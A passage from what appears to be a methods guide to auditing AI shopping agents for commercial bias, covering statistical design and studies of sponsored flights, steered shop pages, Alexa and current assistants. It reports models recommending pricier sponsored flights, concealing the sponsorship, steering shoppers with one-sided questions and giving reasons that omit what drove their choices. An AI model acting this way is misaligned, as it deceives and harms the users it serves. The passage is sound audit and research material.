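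The choice of unit can matter when shares are close to 0% or 100%. Suppose the tie raises the seller's share from 40% to 60% under the vague request and from 2% to 8% under the detailed one. The effect in percentage points is larger for the vague request (20 against 6), but the effect on the odds is larger for the detailed one. The odds are the chance that the agent chooses the seller divided by the chance that it doesn't, and they rise by a factor of 2.25 under the vague request and about 4.3 under the detailed one. Percentage points are better for estimating how many purchases the tie changes, and odds are better for judging how strongly it influences the agent. In the first example, both units lead to the same conclusion.

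*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) proposes another unit, measuring a marketing cue's effect on a shopping agent by the price premium the cue can offset. Applied to a tie, this might mean that a commission makes the agent willing to buy a pack costing $1 more. The figure depends on how much weight the agent gives to price. If that weight is small, even a weak influence can appear to be worth a lot, so the paper warns against reading the raw amounts as a measure of a cue's strength.

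A very stable default can also hide a tie's effect. If an agent already chooses one coffee 96% of the time, giving that coffee's seller a tie can raise its share by at most 4 percentage points. If the tie belongs to a seller the agent almost never chooses, a moderate bias may not change the outcome. Auditors can address this by testing products among which the agent's choices are split when there is no tie. They can also rotate the tie among sellers, much as Salvi and colleagues assigned sponsorship to books at random.

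It is harder to keep the products the same. A detailed request usually leads an agent to search for a different phrase, which brings back different products. The Search Engine Journal writer avoided this by saving each list. For agents that read web pages, researchers can use ABxLab, which, according to the MIT Media Lab, intercepts a page and changes details such as a price or rating before the agent sees it. Neither method reproduces the agent's own search, so an auditor who also wants to test that has to accept that the lists will differ. Subtracting the cells without the tie corrects for this only if the different lists change the seller's share by the same amount with and without the tie.

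### Repeated runs and different wordings

Agents can give different answers to the same request, so a single run of each version is weak evidence of how the versions differ. On average, Haiku 4.5 chose its most frequent product 67% of the time. At that rate, two runs of the same request will both pick that product only about 45% of the time, and they will end in different purchases roughly half of the time. A shopper who tried a vague request and a detailed one once each could easily see a difference that the extra detail had not caused.

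Each run should be a fresh session, so that an earlier purchase doesn't influence a later one. Mixing runs from the four cells is also better than finishing one cell before starting the next, because an operator might switch to another model partway through the audit. The Search Engine Journal test shows that this alone could change which product wins.

When an agent returns several products instead of buying one, the auditor needs to measure how much its answers overlap. One measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of products that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five products that share three would score 3/7, or about 43%. Amplifying uses this measure to test how consistent ChatGPT and Google AI Mode are when they receive the same question repeatedly.

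Repeating a request shows how much an agent's responses to it vary, but not whether the results hold for other wordings. The results of running "buy AA batteries" 200 times might be specific to that phrase. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of research on models as consumers, reports some evidence that models make economically rational choices, but also that this evidence is highly sensitive to changes in the prompt. Even a plain instruction can suggest a priority. The agents in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) were told to "add the best product from the open tabs to the shopping cart". The word "best" may direct an agent towards quality in a way that "buy a product" would not.

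A better use of 200 runs per cell is therefore to run ten wordings of the request 20 times each. The auditor writes a vague and a detailed version of each wording, calculates D for each pair and averages the ten values. Suppose the average is again 19 points and the ten values have a standard deviation of 25 points. These numbers are also invented but plausible, since chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 21 points with so few runs per wording. The standard error is 25/√10, or about 8 points. With only ten values, the multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96, so the interval is about 1 to 37 points.

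This interval is wider than the one from a single wording, but it describes how the agent treats requests of that kind, not just one particular sentence. Similarly, an audit of batteries alone can't establish how the agent buys coffee, so the auditor should repeat the comparison across several product categories and report how much the results vary.

### The order of the list

Models may also favour products because of their position in a list. *A Cue's Hidden Price* reports a strong *primacy bias*, a preference for products near the start of the list, and concludes that any evaluation based on choices must control for it. If the affiliated seller is always listed first, the auditor can't separate the effect of affiliation from the effect of position.

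The effect seems to vary a lot between products. The Search Engine Journal writer showed the three Claude models the results of eight skincare searches, each ten times in the catalogue's order and ten times in reverse. On a sunscreen search, all three almost stopped choosing the catalogue's top product when it moved from first to last. Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 did the same with lip balm. Over all eight searches, Haiku 4.5 chose the top product 28 times out of 80 when it came first and 11 times when it came last, while Sonnet 5 chose it 15 times and 11 times. But in the six searches with 50 choices per model, Haiku 4.5 chose the first product only 8% of the time and Sonnet 5 never did.

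None of the models mentioned position in the reasons they gave, even where it clearly affected their choices. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat an agent's explanation as a full account of why it chose a product, because a commission may have influenced the choice even if the agent doesn't mention it.

Reversing a list is a quick check for primacy, but it misses a bias against products in the middle. In *Does Rank Still Matter?* (2026), Wadi and Ma ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with data on human shoppers. The agents searched more extensively than people did and were less affected by rank, but they were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list, a pattern absent from the human data. Reversing a list of 20 moves the tenth product only to eleventh place, so a product that is disadvantaged by being in the middle will be disadvantaged in both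 versions.

Random shuffling avoids this problem. The auditor can generate 200 different orders and use each one once in every cell, so that no cell gets a more favorable set of positions. Shuffling also removes any advantage that the operator's ranking gave the affiliated seller, so it is right for testing how the model chooses from a list, but an audit of the whole agent has to keep the original order.

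The model's *reasoning effort*, the setting that controls how much it works through a problem before answering, can also affect the results. In their study of rank, Wadi and Ma found that position affected the final choice mainly at lower effort. Higher effort also reduced the disadvantage of the middle positions in every model that had shown it. An operator might choose low effort because it is cheaper, so results at high effort may not apply to the deployed product. Auditors who control this setting should use the deployed agent's value if they know it, and keep it the same in all four cells.

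## Giving an agent a commercial interest and watching its choices

The four-cell design requires runs with a commercial tie and runs without it. An outside auditor can't switch a deployed agent's ties on and off, but anyone with access to the underlying model can build a simple agent and give it a commercial interest, for instance by naming a sponsor in the system prompt. If nothing else changes between the runs, the auditor can attribute any shift in the agent's choices to that interest.

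Researchers have put commercial interests in the system prompt, the role the agent plays, the question it asks before buying, and the shop's pages. The results differ a lot, partly because in some tests researchers only mention an interest, while in others they tell the model to serve it.

### Sponsored flights

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as the assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt named three sponsoring airlines, which the researchers drew at random for each trial. A user then asked for a flight to Mumbai, and the model had to suggest one of two flights with similar schedules, either a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 or another airline's at $500 to $699. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

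Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, Qwen-3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Because the sponsors changed at random, a preference for particular airlines can't explain these rates. The sponsored flight was nearly a dominated option, since it cost about twice as much and was on average no better.

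Wu and colleagues report no runs without the sponsorship instruction, so their test covers only the half of the four-cell design in which the agent has a commercial tie. It doesn't measure how many models would pick the more expensive flight without that instruction, though presumably few would.

The models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users of apparently high social status, such as a neurosurgeon or a senior attorney, and 48.6% of the time to users of apparently low status, such as a warehouse worker. Some of this gap may come from the purpose of the trip, because the high-status users wanted to attend a concert or visit friends, while the low-status users had a family emergency or an urgent problem with a landlord. The figures for individual models also need care, since the paper gives Gemini 3 Pro's rate for low-status users as 27% in one place and 0% in another.

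Letting the models reason before answering raised the rate for high-status users by 17.5 percentage points. The rate for low-status users fell by 9 points, but this drop was not statistically significant. An auditor should therefore also keep the user's profile the same in every test condition.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored flight every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the user and the reasoning setting. When models mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The experiment measured only what the models wrote, so it does not show what they would have booked.

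### Commission rates and the user's wealth

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models respond to the size of the commission. They told the models how much money the user had, from $400 to $200,000, and whether the site earned 1%, 10% or 20% of a sponsored ticket's price. They then fitted this equation for each model:

P(sponsored) = σ(a + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ)

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and non-sponsored flights, w is the user's wealth, and r is the commission rate. σ turns any number into a probability. The term a sets the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. β measures how strongly the model avoids recommending that flight as its extra cost becomes a larger share of the user's wealth, and γ measures how strongly the model responds to the commission in dollars.

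If the flights cost $1,350 and $600, the extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of a user with $5,000 but less than 0.4% for a user with $200,000. The site earns $13.50 at the lowest commission rate and $270 at the highest. The researchers rescaled both quantities by their standard deviations so that β and γ are comparable.

Most models gave more weight to the user's finances (β) than to the company's earnings (γ). With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro had a β of 2.57 and a γ of 0.01, and GPT-5.1 had a β of 0.81 and a γ of 0.35. Some estimates are meaningless, such as the γ of 229.36 for Grok-3 without reasoning, which chose the sponsored flight almost every time and left too little variation to measure.

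*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this part of the study with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 100 trials for each combination. The table gives the share of trials in which the model recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | User has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

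Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 5 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 raised it by 78 to 80 points. Most of that increase came in the first step up from $500, which doesn't cover the sponsored ticket. Among users who could afford either flight, greater wealth raised the rate from about 71% to about 90%.

Both studies gave the commission rate to models that already had an instruction to favour sponsors, so they don't show the effect of a commission figure by itself. The results therefore don't establish that the commission figures in Shopify's search results are harmless.

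The replication by Maier and colleagues supports the general finding that wealth matters more than commission, but not their claim that their regression closely matches the original. They compare their value for the parameter *a*, 0.81, with the original value for GPT-3.5, 0.86, but the two numbers appear to be on different scales. The original paper lists 0.00 for Claude 4.5 Opus, with a perfect fit, which makes sense only if 0.00 is a probability and the model never recommended the sponsored flight. The replication's 0.81 is in log-odds, where zero would mean 50%. It corresponds to a probability of about 69%, compared with 86% in the original.

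### Repeating the flight test

Maier and colleagues also ran the main flight test on ten open-weight models and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten did so more often for high-status users. The behaviour is therefore not limited to the models in the original study.

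GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials. Maier and colleagues compare this with an earlier rate of 71% and suggest that OpenAI changed the model in between, since the name "GPT-4o" covers several versions. That is plausible, but they calculated the 71% from the original regression, in which the models also had information about the user's wealth and the commission. They also treated the original values as log-odds. If the values are probabilities, the earlier rate would be about 88%. Neither earlier figure comes from the same test as the 45%, so the size of the drift is unknown. To detect drift, an auditor should record the exact model version and repeat identical prompts.

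The replication also tested whether users could protect themselves by adding a short sentence to the request:

| Addition to the user's request | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
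| Make a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table worked best, but it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. The same instruction without a table cut the rate to 2.4% in the open models, so the table itself may have contributed little. As in the earlier comparisons of vague and detailed requests, the operator's preference has much less influence once the user supplies a rule for choosing. An auditor would have to ask for a table without mentioning price to measure the table's own effect.

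The request to disregard sponsorship instructions also partly makes up for the missing control. With this request but the same flights and system prompt, the open models recommended the sponsored flight only 3.7% of the time. This suggests that the sponsorship instruction, rather than a preference for expensive flights, caused most of the original 46.9% rate.

### Errors by automated judges

Studies with thousands of replies usually use another language model, called a *judge*, to classify them. When Maier and colleagues first rebuilt the flight study from its published description, three faults in the scoring changed the results without producing an error message.

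The researchers had limited the judge's output to 64 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A judge that reasoned before answering used up all 64 and returned nothing, which the program recorded as "unclear". The measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, but the researchers had expected about 65% based on the original results.

Some of the tested models put their answer to the user in a field meant for reasoning. The program read the usual field instead, so it stored an empty reply and never judged it.

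The third fault affected the measurement of disclosure. The judge could read the tested model's private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. The judge concluded that the model had disclosed the sponsorship, although the user would never have seen those words. The measured rate of concealed sponsorship was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

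Even with correct code, the measured rate depends on which model judges the replies. On the same 1,000 replies, GPT-4o classified 47% as sponsored recommendations, the open model gpt-oss-120b 65%, and GPT-4o mini 71%. An auditor who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini could mistake the 24-point difference for a change in the agent. The choice of judge mattered far less for the comparison-table request, where the rate for the open models stayed between 1.0% and 1.9%.

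Simple keyword searches can also miscount. In another experiment from the original study, the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high cost, and the users were short of money. Maier and colleagues counted a reply as a promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would count too. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%. That sample is too small to support the estimate, because even if none of the 30 was a warning, the true share could be as high as about 10%. The search flagged 958 of 1,000 replies from the open models, so the main result probably holds, but the exact rate is uncertain.

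An auditor can avoid many of these errors by having the agent record its choice as a product number or put the product in a cart. When the wording matters, as it does for disclosure, people should label a sample of replies and compare their labels with the judge's. The auditor should also keep every raw reply so others can rescore it.

### The role the agent plays

An agent can also acquire a commercial interest from a sentence telling it whom it serves. A shop's assistant may favour the shop's sponsors without being told to, because it takes on the role of a salesperson. Wadi and Ma tested the effect of roles in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026). According to Li's *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), they varied which party the shopping agent was acting for. The subtitle of Wadi and Ma's paper states the finding as "Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias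 in LLM Recommenders".

The flight studies give a rough estimate of how much a model's role matters when it is also instructed to favour sponsors. When Maier and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt telling it to act only in the customer's interests, its rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%. Telling it to act only for the website left the rate almost unchanged, at 47%. When the user asked for an independent adviser instead, GPT-4o's rate fell to 6%, but Google's small gemma-4-E4B model stayed at about 45%. Auditors therefore can't assume that changing a model's role will reduce the effect of a sponsorship instruction.

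To isolate the effect of the agent's role, the auditor should leave out the instruction about sponsors. One version of the system prompt might describe the agent as the battery shop's assistant and the other as the shopper's, with the same sponsored products in both. This comparison is relevant to deployed agents because a retailer's agent usually acts as the shop's assistant, whether or not its prompt mentions sponsors.

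### The question before the purchase

An agent's questions can also favour a sponsor. If the sponsor's headphones are the most comfortable, an agent that asks only about comfort can get a truthful answer that leads to them, even if the user cares more about something another pair does better. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) names one of the few deployed examples of commercial influence on questions, the "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions" of the AI search company Perplexity, which has reportedly phased them out.

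Li tested such questions with simulated shoppers. Each task had two products, which were each stronger on a different attribute and equal on a third. Li fixed how much the shopper cared about each attribute, and GPT-6 Sol then asked the shopper one question. In a separate session, the same model recommended a product without being told which one was sponsored, so the sponsorship could influence the recommendation only through the question and its answer.

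The model asked its question under three kinds of instruction. One was neutral. A soft instruction told the model that the platform benefited from one product, but also told it to remain helpful. A targeted instruction told the model to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and not about the rival product's.

Over 40 cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after both neutral questions and the soft instruction, and 70% of the time after the targeted instruction. Compared with neutral questions, targeted questions led to a worse product for the simulated shopper in 12 cases and a better one in none. A second model made the same choices from the same questions and answers, and a simple statistical recommender showed the same 30-point increase, so the harm came from missing information rather than a weakness in one recommender.

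The soft instruction changed no choices, and in 39 of the 40 cases the model asked about both of the attributes that mattered. This is evidence that a model doesn't automatically serve an interest it knows about. But the test is small. Even if all 40 cases were independent, a result of no changes would be compatible with a true rate of changed choices of about 7%, and the cases share one template. The targeted result shows what a one-sided question can do, but not how often agents ask one.

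An auditor who sees only the conversation may not be able to identify the harm. In one of Li's examples, two simulated shoppers are asked whether comfort or battery life matters more to them, though the two pairs of headphones on offer have equal battery scores. Both answer "wearing comfort", but the first pair would be better for one shopper and the second pair for the other, who cares most about an attribute that the question left out.

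An automated judge can also miss this. It rated the final recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer in all 20 targeted conversations it checked, including five in which the shopper got a clearly worse product. When Li had the judge check whether the question covered the relevant trade-off, it flagged all 20 conversations. Auditors should therefore assess the agent's questions separately from its recommendations.

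### The shop's pages

The interest can also lie outside the agent, in how the shop presents its products. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) built nine simulated marketplaces where agents search, compare and buy. For every request, exactly one product met all of the user's requirements and was the best on each stated preference. The researchers picked other products at random for the shop to favour, then ran each task with and without the favouritism.

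The eight methods of steering were sponsored placement, biased ranking, extra costs that appear late, promotional discounts, preselected add-ons, urgency cues, trust badges, and extra effort for some choices. The products and their true prices stayed the same, and nothing on the pages was false.

Across five model families and 52 tasks, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without steering and 17.3% with it. The drop doesn't only reflect purchases of favoured products, because an agent could also buy another inferior one. Either purchase harms the user, and the drop occurred even though the requests were detailed. A vaguer instruction, such as "buy AA batteries", would give the shop more room to influence the choice.

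Li and colleagues also turned on each method separately in their general shop, using GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort. Without steering, the model always bought the best product. Sponsored placement alone reduced the share of runs in which it did so to 63.3%, biased ranking to 75.0% and late costs to 83.3%, while each of the other methods lowered it by at most 10 points. In a further test, they moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48, so the slot did more than make the product visible.

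A "Sponsored" label may make an agent less likely to choose a product. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* cites research by Allouah and colleagues in which shopping agents penalised products with that label but rewarded endorsements by the platform. An auditor who adds a commercial interest to a page should therefore vary the label and the position separately.

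More reasoning helped. With all eight steering methods on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at low effort and 90.0% at high effort. But when each task had 2,112 products over 88 pages, the model at high effort bought the best product in 90.0% of runs without steering and in none of the 50 runs with it. In every failed run, it stopped on the first page.

These results show that a shop can influence an agent's choices, which is different from an agent favouring its own operator. If an independent agent buys the product that a shop promotes, the shop gains but the agent's operator may earn nothing. The shop's and operator's interests coincide when a retailer runs both the shop and the agent, or when the operator earns a commission on promoted products.

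### Whether the models were only following instructions

In *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, the travel blog View from the Wing objects that the flight study mainly found that language models follow instructions, which is usually desirable. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always best for the user, and that a wealthy traveller might gladly pay more for a better airline.

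Wu and colleagues argue that their prompt was a suggestion, which the models were free to decline. The wording only partly supports this. Two versions of the prompt are polite instructions. One reads "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines", and the other tells the model to "try to guide customers towards purchasing" the sponsors' flights. A third version, which says that company guidelines "recommend" favouring the sponsors, is closer to a suggestion. All three produced similar results, and none mentions a price limit or permits the model to ignore the request.

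Other results are harder to explain as simple obedience. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's best interests, both models often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. In the payday-loan experiment, the system prompt told models to promote the lenders only if they believed it was "necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten models still suggested the lenders in at least 60% of trials, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. The nine may have treated an expensive loan as better than none, but the instruction didn't require them to suggest one.

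The point about quality is weaker for the averages than for individual trips. Airlines differ in quality, but sponsors were chosen at random, so the sponsored airline was the better one only about half the time, and it always cost far more.

Even if the models only obeyed, that wouldn't make the default unbiased, because an obedient agent can still meet the definition of commercial bias. Obedience does change who is responsible. If an operator tells its agent to favour one brand of batteries and the agent complies, most of the blame belongs to the operator.

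An auditor can separate obedience from a tendency to serve the company by varying how strongly the system prompt presents the commercial interest. For an agent choosing batteries, the auditor could write four prompts. The first omits the commercial tie, the second states only that the shop earns more from brand X, the third contains a request to favour brand X, and the fourth contains an instruction to do so even at a higher price. If the agent's choices change with the second prompt, it is acting on the interest without being told to. If they change only with the third or fourth, the agent is mostly just obeying.

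### From planted interests to deployed agents

None of these tests shows that a deployed agent is biased. Grok 4.1 Fast's 83% means that the model would usually recommend the sponsored flight if an operator gave it this kind of prompt and this pair of flights. The same rate would apply to a real booking site only if the site gave the model a similar instruction and its search results, filters and other safeguards didn't change the model's behaviour. Auditors would have to find out separately whether an operator has written such an instruction.

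The results also become outdated quickly. Neither flight study includes models released after the spring of 2026. Tests on later models cover questions and shop pages, and their results are mixed. The soft instruction had no effect on GPT-6 Sol's questions. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted steering in a small shop at high effort but failed completely in a large one. Li and colleagues describe their main test as a stress test, not an estimate of how often deployed agents fail.

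Planted interests are still useful for checking an audit before using it on a real product. The auditor builds an agent with a known bias and tests whether the planned prompts, number of runs and scoring method can detect it. Suppose the agent chooses one brand about half the time, and the auditor compares 200 runs with the planted interest against 200 without it. The margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points, so the audit should detect a planted bias of 20 points but will usually miss one of 5. If the audit misses the planted bias, a clean result for a deployed agent can't rule out a bias of that size.

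## Buying through deployed agents as an ordinary customer

Once an auditor knows how large a bias a test can detect, they can try the test on a product that people use. In a *test purchase*, the auditor poses as an ordinary customer of a deployed agent, makes a request such as "buy AA batteries" and lets the agent proceed as far as the cart or the checkout. The purchase takes place under the same conditions a real customer would face, including the operator's instructions, product search and filters.

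Sending requests straight to the underlying model through its *API*, the connection that software developers use, is cheaper, but an auditor who tests only the API can't assume that customers get the same results. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real users' shopping questions to the public ChatGPT and Gemini websites and, a fraction of a second after each answer, to the corresponding APIs. On average, ChatGPT's website and API had only 12.0% of their cited sites in common, and Gemini's had 14.8%. Chance explains part of this difference, since even repeating a question on the ChatGPT website produced answers with only 26.0% of their cited sites in common. The researchers also couldn't confirm which model the ChatGPT website was running, and they compared the cited sources rather than the recommended products.

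### Mystery shopping of financial advisers

Test purchases come from *mystery shopping*, in which people pose as customers to see how a business treats them. *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) used it to study advisers who, like some agents' operators, can earn more from one recommendation than from another. Professional mystery shoppers made more than 250 visits to advisers in the Boston area (Schoar, 2015, *Middle Class Economics Forum*). Half of the shoppers were in their thirties and half in their early fifties, and all asked how to invest retirement savings held outside their employer's plan.

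The researchers varied what the shoppers already believed or owned. Some wanted to chase past returns, a mistake that suited the advisers' financial interests. Others held a lot of their employer's stock, a mistake the advisers could profit from correcting. A third group already held a diversified portfolio of cheap index funds and had no mistake to correct, but the advisers stood to earn more if these clients moved their money.

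On average, the advisers failed to correct the shoppers' mistakes, and they often reinforced mistakes that benefited the advisers. They encouraged index funds in only 7.5% of sessions and strongly pushed actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, in 50%. They pushed active funds even on shoppers who already had the low-fee, diversified portfolio.

Advisers with a fiduciary duty gave better and less biased advice than those registered only as brokers, according to Schoar. This somewhat supports Lange's standard, but the researchers couldn't assign the duty at random, and more careful advisers may have preferred jobs that carry it.

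An auditor can use the same design on a shopping agent by varying what is already in the cart. In half of the runs, the cart holds a good pack of batteries from an unaffiliated seller, and in the other half it holds an equally good pack from the owned seller. The auditor then asks the agent to check the order and change it if there is something better. An agent that just tends to change orders will replace both packs about equally often, while a biased agent will replace the unaffiliated pack more often.

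### What Alexa put in the cart

In *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) studied Amazon's voice assistant before it ran on a large language model. They turned 1,000 popular search phrases into spoken requests of the form "Alexa!!! buy me a ..." and played them to an Echo, Amazon's smart speaker. At the same moment, a program searched for each phrase on Amazon's desktop site. Both searches used the same Prime account on Amazon's Indian marketplace, with the same internet connection and delivery address.

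Alexa described one product, added it to the cart and offered to order it. After the researchers excluded sponsored results, that product ranked first in Amazon's desktop search for only about 32% of the phrases.

The reasons Alexa gave were often misleading. It described 251 products as "a top result". In a survey of 100 people, 62% took this phrase to mean the first result, but only 19% of the 251 products were first on the desktop page, and 66 weren't on the first page at all. Alexa called another 662 products "Amazon's Choice", a label Amazon says it gives to highly rated, well-priced products that are ready to ship. All 662 had a rating of at least 4 out of 5, but only 23% were among the five cheapest on the page.

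To measure how far Alexa departed from the desktop ranking, Dash and colleagues assumed that each result gets 35% less attention than the one above it. Alexa gives all of the attention to one product. If that product has rank r on the desktop page, its score is:

b = 1 − 0.65^(r − 1)

The score is 0 for the first result, 0.35 for the second and about 0.82 for the fifth. The average over all 1,000 phrases was 0.52. It rose to 0.87 when the researchers ordered the desktop results by price instead. Alexa's choices weren't necessarily bad value, though, because the cheapest result in a search for batteries, for example, may just be the smallest pack.

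The researchers also took 30 phrases on which Alexa and the desktop search disagreed, and asked the 100 people which of the two products they would rather buy. Each person judged ten pairs, and they preferred the top desktop result in 73% of the 1,000 judgements. If the 30 phrases were typical, people would prefer the desktop result for about half of all phrases (0.68 × 0.73). The participants were mostly men in their twenties, and they saw each product's title, price and ratings but not its delivery time, which may have been a factor in Alexa's selection.

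The 68% also needs a baseline. To check that their results were stable, Dash and colleagues repeated searches for 100 of the phrases and found that, for 88% of them, at least seven of the top ten desktop results stayed the same. But the 68% depends on the first result, which can change even when most of the top ten stays the same. Running the desktop search twice at the same moment would show how often the first result differs between identical searches. All of the data also came from one Prime account, so customers without Prime may get different products.

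The study's biggest limitation for an audit of commercial bias is that a difference between two Amazon rankings is not by itself evidence of a commercial motive. Amazon designed both rankings and earns money from both. The voice ranking might give more weight to fast delivery or past orders, which could suit people who can't see a list. In the two transcripts the paper prints, Alexa answered a request for a hiking backpack with one from AmazonBasics, an Amazon brand, and a request for AAA batteries with a pack of Duracell. An auditor would need to show that Alexa tends to depart from the desktop ranking in favour of products that earn Amazon more, and would need a separate test of whether those departures favour Amazon's own products.

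### Comparisons of current assistants

Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports that the marketing firm Jellyfish compared toy recommendations from three assistants in 2026. Alexa for Shopping showed toys from 177 brands, nearly all from Amazon's own store. ChatGPT recommended 24 retailers, and Google's AI Mode recommended 37.

So the assistant a person opens can largely determine which shop gets the sale. But the comparison is only weak evidence of commercial bias. Independent merchants also sell through Amazon's store, and the result doesn't separate their toys from Amazon's own. Customers may also expect a shop's assistant to recommend that shop's range. This is less clear for Amazon, whose "Buy for Me" feature can purchase from other websites, according to the law firm CMS's *AI shopping agents*. Unlike Walmart, Amazon doesn't let people buy its products inside ChatGPT or Gemini, so its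 absence from another assistant's recommendations may be its own decision.

The number of retailers an assistant names is also weak evidence of how evenly it treats them, since ChatGPT could name 24 and still send most shoppers to one. AdExchanger describes Jellyfish's tool as a kind of market survey that asks language models questions such as "What brand of X would you recommend?", which is different from telling an agent to buy a toy and checking what arrives.

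In a larger comparison, Productrise, a company that helps online shops appear in search results, ran the same product searches in AI Mode and ordinary Google Search in the United States and Britain from 9 to 31 August 2026. When the same product appeared in both, AI Mode's main price was 21.6% higher on average, according to Digital Trends' *Google’s AI Mode shows the same products at higher prices*. Prices differed for 38% of the products, and AI Mode's price was higher in about two thirds of those cases. The main seller differed nearly half the time.

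If the 21.6% is an average over all the matched products, including those with equal prices, the products whose prices differed must have cost on average about 57% more in AI Mode (21.6/0.38). A gap that large suggests a few extreme cases account for much of the average, so an auditor would want to check that the matched listings had the same pack size and condition. PPC Land explains that the comparison covered only a block of free listings on the ordinary results page.

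Google told reporters that it hadn't verified the study and that both kinds of search draw on the same product data. According to MediaPost, the study doesn't suggest that Google inflates prices. The price gap could come from a different choice of seller, even if nobody paid Google. An auditor would have to find that the more expensive sellers had a tie to Google before calling the gap commercial bias.

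Consumer organisations have tested live assistants too, though mainly for the quality of their advice. *Can you get a good deal using AI this Black Friday?*, from the British consumer group Which?, found that chatbots did a reasonable job of finding deals but were haphazard about prices. ChatGPT recommended models that didn't exist when Consumer Reports asked it for help buying a car. Such tests can reveal bad advice but not which seller an agent would have paid.

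### Setting up the accounts

A test purchase needs a comparison, and the easiest one to control is between *matched accounts*, which have the same membership type, delivery area, payment method and settings, and differ only in the feature under test. The auditor should also compare identical accounts to measure how much purchases vary by chance. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question to ChatGPT, its product lists had an average Jaccard similarity of only about 18%. This is a low estimate because they counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. But ChatGPT's answers differed from one another about as much as they did from those of Google's AI Overviews.

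Matched accounts should send their requests at the same time, because prices and stock can change within hours. If one account buys the last pack, the other can't choose it, so a coin toss should decide which account goes first. The auditor should also check straight after each run that the main alternatives were still in stock, because passing over a cheaper pack that has sold out isn't bias.

An account's history can also affect what the agent chooses. A fresh account shows what the agent does when it knows nothing about the customer, but most real customers have bought something before. Testing also adds to the account's history. Alexa sometimes explained a choice as "based on order history" when the account had searched for the same phrase before. Starting a fresh session for each run may not be enough if every run uses the same account.

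To test personalisation directly, the auditor can prepare two sets of older accounts. One set has regularly bought the owned brand of batteries, and the other an unaffiliated brand with a similar price and rating. If the agent is only following its customers' habits, it should reorder the usual brand about equally often for both. Suppose the auditor sends 200 pairs of simultaneous requests. In 40 pairs, the agent reorders the owned brand for its regular buyer but switches the other customer to something else. In 18 pairs, the reverse happens, and in the remaining 142 the agent treats both customers alike. These numbers are invented, but they show how to calculate the difference:

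(40 − 18)/200 = 0.11

SE = √[40 + 18 − (40 − 18)²/200] / 200 ≈ 0.037

The agent favors the owned brand by 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 18 points. This interval treats the 200 pairs as independent. If they come from only a few accounts, the real uncertainty is greater, because runs from the same account tend to be similar. An operator may also be testing different versions of its agent on different customers. For both reasons, twenty accounts with ten runs each are better than one account with 200.

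The test purchases should include both practical and personal products, because customers may give an agent more freedom when buying batteries than when buying clothes. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), people used Amazon's Rufus to shop for both kinds, including a monitor and an outfit for a summer wedding.

### Recording the purchase

The auditor should keep enough detail for someone else to check each purchase. The most important items are:

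| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The request, time, account and app version | Others can repeat the run |
| Every offer shown, with its position and any ad label | The agent may have passed over a better one |
| The agent's questions, reasons and disclosures | They may have misled the customer |
| The price quoted, the price in the cart and the amount charged | They may differ |
| The seller and the company that ships the product | One listing may have several sellers |
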